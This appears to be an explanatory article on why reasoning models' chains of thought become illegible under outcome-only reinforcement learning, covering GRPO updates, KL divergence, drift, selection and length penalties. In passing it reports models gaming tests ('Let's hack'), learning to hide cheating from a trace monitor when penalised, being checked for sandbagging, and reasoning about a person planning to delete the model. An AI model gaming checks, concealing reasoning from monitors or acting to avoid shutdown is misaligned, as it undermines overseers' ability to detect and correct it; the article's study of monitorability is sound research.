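# Random drift and selection as explanations of unreadable AI reasoning

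## How reinforcement learning leaves the reasoning text ungraded

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Most traces are prose that a person who knows the subject can follow. In others, the model switches language mid-sentence, gives a common word its own meaning, or writes several lines with no visible connection to the problem, yet still answers correctly. A trace is illegible when a competent human reader, or another model, cannot follow it. Researchers disagree about why models come to write this way. The disagreement starts from the fact that training rewards the final answer and does not grade the trace.

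Illegible traces are the exception in most models. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score traces from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). All five models they tested averaged above 97% of the maximum, and no trace scored below 2. But they scored only traces that led to correct answers, and they had no access to the traces of OpenAI's closed models, which supply most of the strange examples below.

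This matters in practice because developers read traces to check what a model is doing. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers gave a model in training some half-finished code and told it to make all the tests pass, while a second model, GPT-4o, monitored it for cheating. GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it could read the trace as well as the edits and commands, because the model in training often wrote things like "Let's hack" before it subverted the tests. METR, an independent evaluator, also used traces in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its staff and a monitoring model searched 81 transcripts for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. They found none, but they did find passages of non-standard language, and this kind of search becomes less useful as more of the text becomes hard to understand.

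### What the reward depends on

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the problem and everything written so far, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The reasoning trace comes before the answer, so the probabilities of the answer's tokens depend on the trace.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented case of training that leaves the reasoning ungraded. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a template that requires the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For a maths problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one. For a coding problem, it runs the submitted code against test cases. The only other reward is for using the tags correctly, regardless of the text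 between them. In outcome-only reinforcement learning like this, the reward depends on the final answer and never on the content of the reasoning. When a program can check the answers, researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write down what such training maximises. For a problem *x* with correct answer *y*, it is the probability that the model π gives *y*, added up over every trace *z* that it might write on the way:

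$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

This sum has no term for how the trace reads. A trace affects reward only through the last factor, the probability of a right answer given that trace. Two traces that lead to the right answer equally often have the same expected reward, even if one is clear English and the other is noise. A trace that leads there more often has a higher expected reward, so the text can affect reward even though it isn't graded. The rival accounts disagree mainly about whether illegible text raises that last factor.

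### One update, step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls GRPO the "workhorse" of reasoning training.

For each maths problem, the model writes a group of complete attempts, called rollouts, each with a trace and an answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 per problem. If 4 of the 16 end in the right answer, those 4 get a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0, leaving aside the reward for tags.

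The mean reward in the group is 0.25. Subtracting it leaves 0.75 for a correct rollout and −0.25 for a wrong one. GRPO then divides by the spread of the rewards (their standard deviation, here about 0.43). The result is the rollout's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the average attempt at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.

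GRPO then assigns that one number to every token in the rollout, in both the reasoning trace and the answer. The update makes each token somewhat more probable in its context if the rollout was correct, and somewhat less probable if it was wrong. The original version of the algorithm also averages over the rollout's length, so each token in a long rollout gets a smaller adjustment, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update can change the probabilities.

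So the line of algebra that solved the problem and a pointless word three lines later both get an advantage of +1.73. Only a comparison across rollouts can separate them. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the pushes on a word that appears equally often in successes and failures tend to cancel. On hard problems the pushes are also lopsided. If only 1 rollout in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.87, more than twice the figure above, and everything in it gets that advantage, useful or not. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group gives no learning signal. *RePO* (2025) points out this weakness of GRPO on problems that are too easy or too hard.

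DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 training steps with 512 rollouts in each, or more than five million rollouts. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later up to 65,536, but it was scored only on its answer and its tags. The model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Grading every token

In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the developer supplies examples, each typically a problem with a trace and an answer, and trains the model to imitate them. At every position, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the next token in the example. Shao and colleagues put both methods into one formula, in which a coefficient scales each token's contribution to the update. In GRPO the coefficient depends on the advantage. In supervised fine-tuning it is 1 for every token, so if the model favours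 an odd word in the middle of a trace, training corrects it at that word. The method teaches whatever style the examples have, clear or not, so a model fine-tuned on strange traces will learn to write strange traces.

To say how far a model has moved from some reference, researchers mostly use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two probability distributions *P* and *Q* over the same set of texts, it is

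$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The divergence from *P* to *Q* measures how much more probable *P* makes a text than *Q* does, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over texts drawn from *P*. It is zero when the distributions are identical and infinite when *Q* gives zero probability to a text that *P* can produce. The order of the distributions matters. If one writer uses "cost" and "price" equally often and another uses them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.51 from the first writer to the second and 0.37 from the second to the first.

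Sullivan and Koller define a model's "language drift" as the KL divergence from human language to the model, averaged over problems. Nobody can compute it without the full distribution of human language, which they treat as a fixed but unknown point. Their definition also counts some legible writing as drift. A model that wrote only short, clear English sentences would count as having drifted far, because it would give very low probability to most of what people write.

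GRPO itself also uses KL divergence. The original algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to the divergence between the model in training and a reference copy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. This penalty is an anchor, meaning any part of training that pulls the trace towards ordinary language, but it is often weak. Shao and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.04. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers used 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the anchor moved with the model. Many implementations drop the penalty altogether, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*.

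Some developers have graded the trace as well as the answer during reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues tried a version of GRPO in which a separate model scored each step of the reasoning, and it did better than scoring answers alone. DeepSeek-AI decided against this for R1-Zero because a model can learn to game a grader model during a long training run, and because the company suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back. OpenAI avoids it for safety reasons. When its researchers penalised a model for traces that revealed cheating, the model cheated less often, but the monitor could detect almost none of the cheating that remained. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on traces, and Korbak, Carroll, Baker and colleagues, writing for the company, describe an "ongoing commitment" to keep direct pressure off them. However, a developer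 who leaves the trace ungraded so that it keeps revealing misbehaviour also gives up the most direct way to keep it readable.

### Five things people call illegible

Discussions of strange traces tend to lump together texts that have little in common.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace. Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. These figures come from the model's system card, as quoted in the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The foreign words often made sense in context. Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing languages counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too. They cite a 1980 linguistics paper titled "Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish y termino en español".

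Some reasoning text is clipped shorthand. In a METR test where an executive named Kyle is about to delete an AI system, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max wrote, "If Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops". Readers can easily fill in the missing words. Private jargon can look like shorthand without saving any words. For example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", written in the house style of Anthropic's Claude models, uses seven words to say that only owners can merge.

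In **semantic shift**, the grammar stays normal but a familiar word refers to something new. Sullivan and Koller trained a small Llama model on school maths problems with outcome-only rewards. In one problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges 100 dollars less a 30% discount. In its trace, the model calls the 100 dollars the "total cost of the dog", subtracts 30, and correctly answers that the grooming costs 70. The problem never mentions the price of the dog. One such trace from a model this small could be a slip, and only a consistent pattern would show that a word has acquired a new meaning. This kind of shift is the easiest to miss, because a reader can follow every sentence and still misunderstand it.

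**Loops of repeated odd words.** OpenAI's o3 is the usual example, with strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

A GPT-5 trace that METR published contains strings of unrelated tokens, such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", along with stray quotation marks, and then moves on to "Now final code steps". Unlike the sentence about Kyle, these strings have no plausible expansion into full sentences.

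These kinds of unreadable text can be hard to tell apart. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also wrote, in an otherwise readable passage, that some solutions might be invalid because of "code illusions", which could be a word with a shifted meaning or a stray word. The kinds are still worth distinguishing because they may have different causes. In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a researcher who had studied o3's traces compared the finished model with a version from before its safety training. The earlier version showed much semantic shift but few of the extreme loops. The researcher therefore attributed the loops to safety training, the shift to outcome-only reinforcement learning, and compression to length penalties. Another commenter replied that even the earlier version was harder to read than any other lab's model, which suggests that something particular to OpenAI's training was already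 having an effect. Neither had a controlled experiment. But if the first commenter is even partly right, evidence about o3's loops does little to explain why a model clips its sentences.

### Drift, selection and hitchhiking

Three competing explanations of illegible text take their names from population genetics. A gene variant can become common because it helps the animals that carry it to breed (selection), or because those animals happen to breed more by luck (drift). It can also spread because it sits beside a helpful variant on the same chromosome (hitchhiking). In the analogy to reasoning traces, rollouts correspond to animals and reward corresponds to offspring.

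Under the neutral drift account, a word or phrasing that doesn't affect reward becomes more or less common by chance, depending on which rollouts the model samples. Under the directional selection account, compressed or encoded text spreads because it helps the model reach correct answers. Under the hitchhiking account, the text doesn't help the model answer correctly, but it tends to occur in rollouts that succeed for other reasons, and the update reinforces it along with everything else in them.

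Sullivan and Koller use "language drift" to mean how far a model has moved from human language, whatever the cause. Neutral drift is one possible cause, but measuring the distance alone cannot show that chance was responsible.

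## The case for neutral drift

Some wording choices don't affect whether a model gets the right answer. It can open a line with "so" or "thus", or call an unknown "the number" or "the value", without changing the algebra. Readers complain when a person strays too far from normal usage, but outcome-only training has no such correction. According to the neutral drift account, random changes in these choices accumulate until the reasoning no longer reads like ordinary language.

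### Why a useless word still moves

Take a word that the model may or may not use in its trace. Let $u_i$ be 1 if rollout *i* contains the word and 0 if it doesn't, and let $A_i$ be that rollout's advantage. In a group of *G* rollouts, the average push on the word is

$$S = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} u_i A_i$$

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so *S* is positive only if the word appears more often in the better rollouts than in the worse ones. Averaged over many groups, *S* equals the covariance between using the word and the advantage. For a neutral word, which neither affects the reward nor tends to accompany anything that does, this covariance is zero.

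The push averages zero across groups, but it can be nonzero in any single group. Suppose the model writes eight rollouts and four are correct. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct rollouts have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The model uses the word half the time, and in this group it appears by chance in three correct rollouts and one wrong one. The push is (3 − 1)/8 = 0.25.

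The expected push was 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 (each rollout contributes a variance of 1/4, and √(8 × 1/4)/8 ≈ 0.18). A push of 0.25 is therefore unremarkable, since chance produces one at least that large, in either direction, in 29% of such groups. The push is exactly zero in only 27% of them.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified version of the GRPO update. When the model chooses between two wordings, this update changes the probability of each by roughly the step size times *S*. With a step size of 0.1, the lucky word goes from 50% to 52.5%.

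Nothing then pulls the probability back, because the next group starts from 52.5% and the expected push is again zero. A KL penalty would pull it towards the old value, but many developers leave the penalty out or make it very weak. More rollouts shrink the noise but don't remove it. If all 512 rollouts in one of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training steps faced the same choice, the standard deviation of the push would be about 0.02.

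### How small accidents add up

Population geneticists have a standard model of this process, which Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen (2024), in *Population genetics*, explain for physicists. In the Wright–Fisher model, a population has a fixed size *N*, and each new generation consists of *N* random draws, with replacement, from the one before. If a gene variant has frequency *x*, its expected frequency in the next generation is also *x*, but the actual frequency varies around that with variance

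$$\frac{x(1-x)}{N}$$

These small changes accumulate because each generation copies the last one, including its accidental changes. A variant that drops to zero can't come back, so eventually one variant takes over, which geneticists call fixation. In simulations with a population of 10 and two variants that started out equally common, every run lost one of them. With a population of 100, only some runs lost a variant in the time simulated.

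Drift in training closely resembles genetic drift. In the simplified update, the probability $p$ of a neutral wording changes with variance $\eta^2 p(1-p)/G$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $G$ is the number of rollouts. This is the Wright–Fisher formula for a population of $G/\eta^2$. At a step size of 0.1, eight rollouts correspond to a population of 800, and 512 rollouts to one of about 51,000.

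In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026), the chance that two random draws differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/*N* each generation, so it halves in about 0.69*N* generations. That is about 550 updates for the eight rollouts and about 35,000 for the 512, which is more than three times the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. If the step size were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the 35,000 would fall below 4,000. So chance could have changed R1-Zero's wording very little or a great deal, depending on the effective step size for a single choice of words. This isn't the learning rate that a developer sets, and it is hard to measure in a large network.

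*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) applies the same model to text. In the simplest case, a program counts how often each word occurs in a text, generates a new text by drawing words at random with those frequencies, and repeats. The word frequencies then follow the Wright–Fisher model exactly. Rare words disappear first. A word that makes up one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from the next thousand words. Riis studies models that learn from published machine-written text, not reinforcement learning, but the sampling problem is the same.

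Riis's work also shows why neutral drift has difficulty explaining *strange* text, since drift by itself mostly makes text more ordinary. In the Wright–Fisher model, a variant's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting frequency. If a language model uses a normal phrase 999 times in 1,000 and an odd one once, the normal phrase will almost certainly take over. When Riis repeatedly retrained a simple model on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, rare word combinations vanished and the continuations became more generic.

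A defender of the account can make two replies. The first is that a trace involves many choices. If 10,000 of them are free, and each has an odd alternative with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, the odd alternative will eventually take over by chance in about ten of them. A reader who meets ten unfamiliar usages in the same trace may well fail to follow the reasoning.

The other reply is that new variants keep appearing. A language model gives at least a little probability to every token, so it occasionally writes something new, much as genes mutate. If each of *N* individuals mutates with probability μ per generation, there are *N*μ new variants per generation, and each has a 1/*N* chance of taking over if it is neutral. The *N*s cancel, so in the long run replacements happen at rate μ regardless of population size. The biologist Motoo Kimura argued from the 1960s that most molecular evolution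 works like this. By analogy, odd phrasings could keep replacing ordinary ones for as long as training continued, and larger batches wouldn't prevent it.

Language models don't fit the analogy perfectly. Chen and colleagues calculated how random rewards change the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the options. In a choice between two tokens, their update lowers entropy on average when the more common token has less than about 82% of the probability, and raises it above that threshold. The update works on log-probabilities, so chance can multiply a rare token's probability several times over but can only lower it towards zero. The wording still drifts, but when one option has nearly all the probability, the update tends to shift some back to the others.

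### What Sullivan and Koller proved

The argument so far shows that chance can move neutral wording. Sullivan and Koller proved in October 2026 that outcome-only rewards put no limit on how far the wording can go. In symbols, their measure of language drift for a model π is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\big(P^{HL}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $P^{HL}$ is the distribution of traces and answers in human language, and the average is over problems *x*.

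Sullivan and Koller treat a reinforcement learning run as any sequence of checkpoints in which the expected reward never falls. In Theorem 1, they prove that such sequences can reach any amount of drift, from any starting model and for any set of problems.

To prove it, they construct an extreme model. For each problem, they take the trace that human language makes least likely and attach the most likely correct answer. The extreme model, π\*, always gives that trace and that answer. They then mix it with the starting model π₀:

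$$\pi_n = \frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n+1}\right)\pi^*$$

As *n* grows, the mixture puts more weight on the extreme model. The mixture's expected reward can't fall below the starting model's, because no model has a higher expected reward than π\*. Every other trace and answer becomes *n* + 1 times less likely, which adds approximately ln(*n* + 1) to the drift, so the drift can grow without limit. At *n* = 99, the extreme model has 99% of the weight and the drift has risen by about 4.6. At *n* = 999,999, it has risen by about 13.8.

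**Theorem 2** covers supervised fine-tuning. Here, a training run is any sequence of checkpoints whose cross-entropy (the average penalty per example) on the example texts never rises. For any such run, the drift stays below some finite limit.

The proof splits the distance from human language to the model into two parts. One is the distance from human language to the example texts, which training doesn't change. The other depends on how badly the model predicts the examples, which by assumption never gets worse than at the start. The second part needs a correction because human language and the examples weight texts differently. The correction is finite if both give every possible text some probability, which Sullivan and Koller assume.

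The theorems make precise a difference between the two kinds of training that researchers had described only informally. If rewards did limit drift, the neutral account would fail, so Theorem 1 removes one possible objection to it.

But the theorem concerns only what training permits. The proof goes from the starting model to the mixture in a single jump and never uses an actual update rule, so it doesn't show whether GRPO would reach the mixture or how many steps it would need. The theorem also doesn't distinguish chance from selection, since a model that drifted because strange text earned more reward would satisfy it equally well. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that RLVR allows drift to arise but "does not in itself *cause* language drift to occur".

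The limit in Theorem 2 can also be too large to matter. It grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the example data. If the two probabilities differ by a factor of 2 at each token of a 1,000-token trace, that ratio is already about 10³⁰¹. Sullivan and Koller note that a fine-tuning run could in practice drift further than a reinforcement learning run on the same task.

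The measure causes more trouble because it also counts some legible writing as drift. The proof of Theorem 1 uses the least human-like trace, but it would work with any fixed trace. The drift would still go to infinity if the trace were a worked solution from a textbook instead of gibberish.

Small changes in style add up too. Suppose people choose equally between "so" and "thus", and a model chooses "so" 57% of the time. That adds only 0.01 to the drift, but a trace with 1,000 independent choices like it would add about 10. No reader would notice the change, yet by this measure the model has moved more than twice as far as one that has started giving the same string of gibberish 99% of the time. So a high score for language drift, even if someone could compute it, would be weak evidence that a trace had become illegible.

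### RL's Razor

A model that could drift may still stay near its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model there by favoring the solution to a new task that is closest in KL divergence to the original model.

The model learns from its own attempts. If we sample many rollouts and discard the wrong ones, the correct ones don't change, so if they used "so" three times as often as "thus" before, they still do. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that always earn the reward, this filtered one is closest to the original. They also prove that, under certain conditions, repeated training updates end at the always-correct model closest to the original.

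This is the covariance rule with unlimited samples, where filtering by correctness does not change a neutral word's share. The proof requires every update to fit its target exactly, or the errors to shrink fast enough that their sum over training is finite. Training on finite groups of rollouts with a constant step size violates this requirement, because each group adds new sampling error. The theorem describes the average update, but not the fluctuations that produce neutral drift. Shenfeld and colleagues also point out that neural networks don't fully meet the theorem's geometric assumptions.

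Their experiments are harder for a defender of neutral drift to dismiss. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths, science questions and tool use. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty, so nothing explicitly kept the models close to the starting model. At the same accuracy on a new task, these models had moved less from the starting model than those trained by supervised fine-tuning, and they kept more of their earlier abilities. Distance from the starting model accounted for 71% of the variation in how much the language models forgot, and for 96% in a toy task with images of digits.

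So ungraded text doesn't quickly drift in a random direction, at least in a 3-billion-parameter model that goes through its training problems once. However, the comparison was with fine-tuning, so the result shows only that the model moved less than a fine-tuned one, not that it stayed put. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the closest correct solution and fine-tune a network on it directly. That network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so the latter had probably moved further than it needed to. They measured accuracy, forgetting and distance, but didn't test whether people could still read the traces.

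Sullivan and Koller answer that the razor applies to tasks the starting model can nearly do already. On those tasks, training only has to draw out existing behaviour, and they agree that little drift should follow. On a task new to the model, existing behaviour isn't enough. They cite earlier work in which long reinforcement learning runs produced reasoning that the starting model lacked, and suggest that new language arises as a side effect of the search for new behaviour. They tested this hypothesis on three small models.

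The reply explains why a model might have to leave its starting point, but only by abandoning part of the neutral account. Under the covariance rule, a neutral word drifts whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, whether or not the task is new. If wording changes only when the model is discovering how to earn more reward, the change is probably connected to that discovery, and chance alone describes it poorly.

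### Training on coin flips

As a control, a researcher can replace the reward with a coin flip. No word is then more likely to earn reward than any other, so every word is neutral. If the update also treated all words alike, any change in the text would be neutral drift.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) used this kind of training for a different purpose, to measure how much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from correct rewards. Random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model, by 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The form of the traces also changed. This model often reasons by writing computer code that it never runs, and the share of such traces rose from 65% to over 90% under rewards unrelated to correctness.

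Chance could produce a rise like that in a single run. In the Wright–Fisher model, though, a form that starts at 65% dies out 35% of the time. *Spurious Rewards* instead attributes the change to a bias in GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability.

With a typical setting, clipping stops rewarding an increase once a token's probability reaches 1.2 times its old value. A token at 50% can therefore rise by 10 percentage points, to 60%, while a token at 0.1% can rise only to 0.12%. Rare tokens also reach the limit sooner, because a single lucky rollout changes their probability by a larger factor. Clipping therefore removes most of the gain a rare token would get from a lucky rollout but leaves most of a common token's gain in place.

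A matching limit on decreases, at 0.8 times the old value, has the opposite effect. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects mathematically. Under random rewards, the ordinary part of the update has, to a first approximation, no average effect on entropy, which leaves only the effect of clipping. The upper limit concentrates probability on fewer tokens, and the lower limit spreads it out. The directions of these effects depend on the fact that trained language models usually put most of their probability on a handful of tokens. A developer can change the net bias by moving either limit.

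Chen and colleagues tested clipping by switching it off. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards with 16 rollouts per problem, no KL penalty and clipping limits of 20% in each direction. The model's entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Because accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it, Chen and colleagues reject clipping as the explanation for the gains in *Spurious Rewards*. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times larger.

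That disagreement is about accuracy, but the effect on entropy matters more for the wording of traces. Even a small bias matters because it always pushes in the same direction. Random pushes partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total effect of a steady bias grows in direct proportion to that number. A bias one-twentieth the size of a typical random push equals their typical total after 400 updates. Gilestro found a similar bias in networks that learned repeatedly from their own output. Some spread probability more evenly than chance would, and others concentrated it, so each behaved like the Wright–Fisher model with a bias added.

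With clipping on, as is usual, even training without any signal is not a pure random walk, because it favours what the model already tends to write. If the model starts with ordinary English, this should favour familiar phrasing over strange phrasing, which makes chance a weaker explanation for illegible text. Turning clipping off removes the bias but can ruin the training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 unclipped steps, but its accuracy then dropped sharply as the updates became too large.

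Correct rewards can push the form of a trace in another direction. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that correct rewards led Qwen2.5-7B, a related general-purpose model, to use less code in its traces and reason more in ordinary language. Random rewards had no significant effect of that kind. So at least one visible feature of traces depends on whether the reward carries information.

The accuracy gains are a poor guide to what training with random rewards does in general. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, they largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have seen the MATH-500 problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used newly generated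 arithmetic problems, random rewards gave unstable training and marginal gains at best. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause of the gains as unsettled.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that chance alone can change a model a great deal, in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one from slightly later, when the model had begun to learn from more carefully chosen data. In each of 16 repeats, they trained both for 500 updates on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. When the rollouts came from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint started at 13.5% accuracy and gained 4.5 points on average, but one run finished at 80%. The earlier checkpoint started at 2.5% and never finished above 9.5%.

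So chance led repeats of the same experiment to very different results, as neutral drift predicts. The model's existing abilities also mattered. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens and used 32 seeds. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

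None of these random-reward experiments measured readability. The researchers recorded accuracy, entropy and how often traces contained code, which don't show whether a person could follow the text. Falling entropy might mean that a model was settling into clear, repetitive English or into a loop of nonsense. A fairly simple way to test readability would be to train several seeds with coin-flip rewards for thousands of steps, with and without clipping, and have readers score the traces at regular checkpoints. If these traces stayed readable while traces from otherwise identical runs with correct rewards did not, chance would be a poor explanation for the difference.

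## The case for directional selection

Under the directional selection account, an unreadable form spreads because using it earns more reward. Even a small benefit can be enough. Suppose a model uses a certain shorthand in half of its attempts at a problem, and the shorthand raises its success rate from 45% to 55%. The covariance rule then gives an average push of 0.05 per update in the shorthand's favour. In groups of eight rollouts, chance adds pushes with a standard deviation of about 0.18. If the frequencies stayed constant, the steady push would match the typical total from chance after about 13 updates and be nine times as large after 1,000. So if unreadable forms help even slightly, selection should easily outweigh chance in a long training run, but it is hard to show that they help.

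### Length penalties

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that when only correctness is rewarded, a model gets the same reward for a correct answer after 50 tokens as after 2,000. Long traces are slow and expensive, so many developers also reward brevity.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compare three ways of doing this. The first cuts every rollout off at a fixed number of tokens and scores whatever is there. The second puts a target length in the prompt and subtracts a penalty for missing it in either direction. The third compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. A correct rollout of length $n$ gets a reward of $1 + \beta\lambda$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the length term and

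$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

The shortest rollout in the group has λ = 0.5 and the longest has λ = −0.5. Wrong answers can lose reward for being long but never gain any for being short.

With GRPO, even a tiny β can have a large effect. Suppose the model solves a problem in all four of its attempts, using 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. Without the length term, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. With it, the rewards differ slightly, and GRPO divides by their spread, so β cancels out. The advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether β is 0.5 or 0.001. On problems it has mastered, the model then learns only from length. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, avoids this by discarding groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, with success judged before the length penalty is applied.

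A penalty like this rewards the model for using fewer tokens, however it does so. The word "the" adds as much to the penalty as a number that the solution depends on. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) calls this a "flat tax" and argues that it encourages models to delete tokens regardless of meaning. Dropping articles and verbs rarely changes the answer, so a length penalty should select for clipped sentences like the one about Kyle.

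It is less clear that length penalties produce anything stranger than that. A model can also save tokens by thinking less, as happened in several experiments. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked training under two kinds of length penalty. At first, shorter responses were more often correct, but this advantage faded as training went on. Stronger penalties made both length and accuracy fall faster, which the researchers interpret as a move from cutting redundancy to "underthinking". In the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), continued pressure on a model that suggests search queries eventually removed its visible reasoning altogether, and the queries got worse. If these models had been developing a denser code, they should have kept more of their accuracy as the text shrank.

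Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition maths problems. Some traces became 75% shorter. A second model that read only the trace could still usually tell when a user's opinion or a misleading hint had changed the answer, though it did worse after very heavy compression. In 11 of 15 settings, the traces became less useful for predicting the model's answers to similar questions, mainly because the model answered less consistently, which no trace could make up for. One model's traces became 65% shorter and slightly more useful for this. The researchers trained only small add-on weights, so longer or fuller training might change the language more. But the result shows that a model can cut most of its reasoning text without switching to a code.

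Shorthand doesn't always save tokens. Some abbreviations in DeepSeek-V3.2's traces take at least as many tokens as the words they replace, even though its developers used a length penalty.

### Limited context

A model can run out of tokens even if nobody penalises length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write at most 32,768 tokens for much of its training. Suppose a hard problem needs 40,000 tokens of ordinary prose. A rollout in that style never reaches an answer and gets no reward, while one that does the same reasoning in 20% fewer tokens uses 32,000 and finishes within the limit.

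A length limit favors dense wording mainly on hard problems, because responses to easy ones fit anyway. Advantages are also largest on hard problems, so if only the densest of 16 rollouts reaches the right answer within the limit, the update strongly reinforces its wording. The penalty for reaching a limit can also be partial. *FrogNano* gives half the reward to an attempt that solves the task but reaches a limit on context, turns or time, and *Magistral* (2025) reduces the reward gradually as a response nears the maximum length.

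Agents on long tasks face a similar constraint when they replace their earlier text with a summary and continue from it. A summary that holds more useful information per token leaves more room for further work, and it only has to make sense to the model.

Language models can use text that people can hardly read. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) tested BabelTele, a representation that gives up human readability by design and is full of abbreviations and symbols. Several language models assigned it a far lower probability than the original text or an ordinary summary, yet models could still use it to answer questions and recover details. The researchers produced this text by prompting, so the result shows that a dense, unreadable form can work but does not show that training for reward would lead a model to it.

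### Pressure on the trace itself

OpenAI found that penalising the content of a model's reasoning trace can teach the model to hide that content. Companies that want to avoid this can still grade traces by mistake, as OpenAI reported it had done during reinforcement learning. Its staff shared a draft of that report with outside researchers, who responded in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

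Because the same network writes both the trace and the answer, training it to write answers that score well with a grader can also change the style of its traces. This indirect pressure should usually favour readable text, since graders tend to score clear answers higher. When it does, it helps keep traces readable and does little to support the selection account. It also makes companies harder to compare, because one model's clear traces might reflect pressure that nobody intended or reported.

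### A new, more efficient language

The most ambitious version of the selection account is that models will develop a new language because it lets them reason better or in fewer tokens than English does. A trace only has to help the model that writes it, so another way of writing might work better than English, which has to work for speakers and listeners with different knowledge.

The best evidence for a step in this direction comes from language mixing. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese reasoning model, often switched to English for a technical term. In one Chinese trace, it used the English word "undefined" to describe a division. That word is one token, while each of the two usual Chinese terms is two tokens, and one of them can also mean "meaningless".

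Li and colleagues also examined checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained with GRPO. They gave each checkpoint maths problems in English and compared responses that mixed languages with those that didn't.

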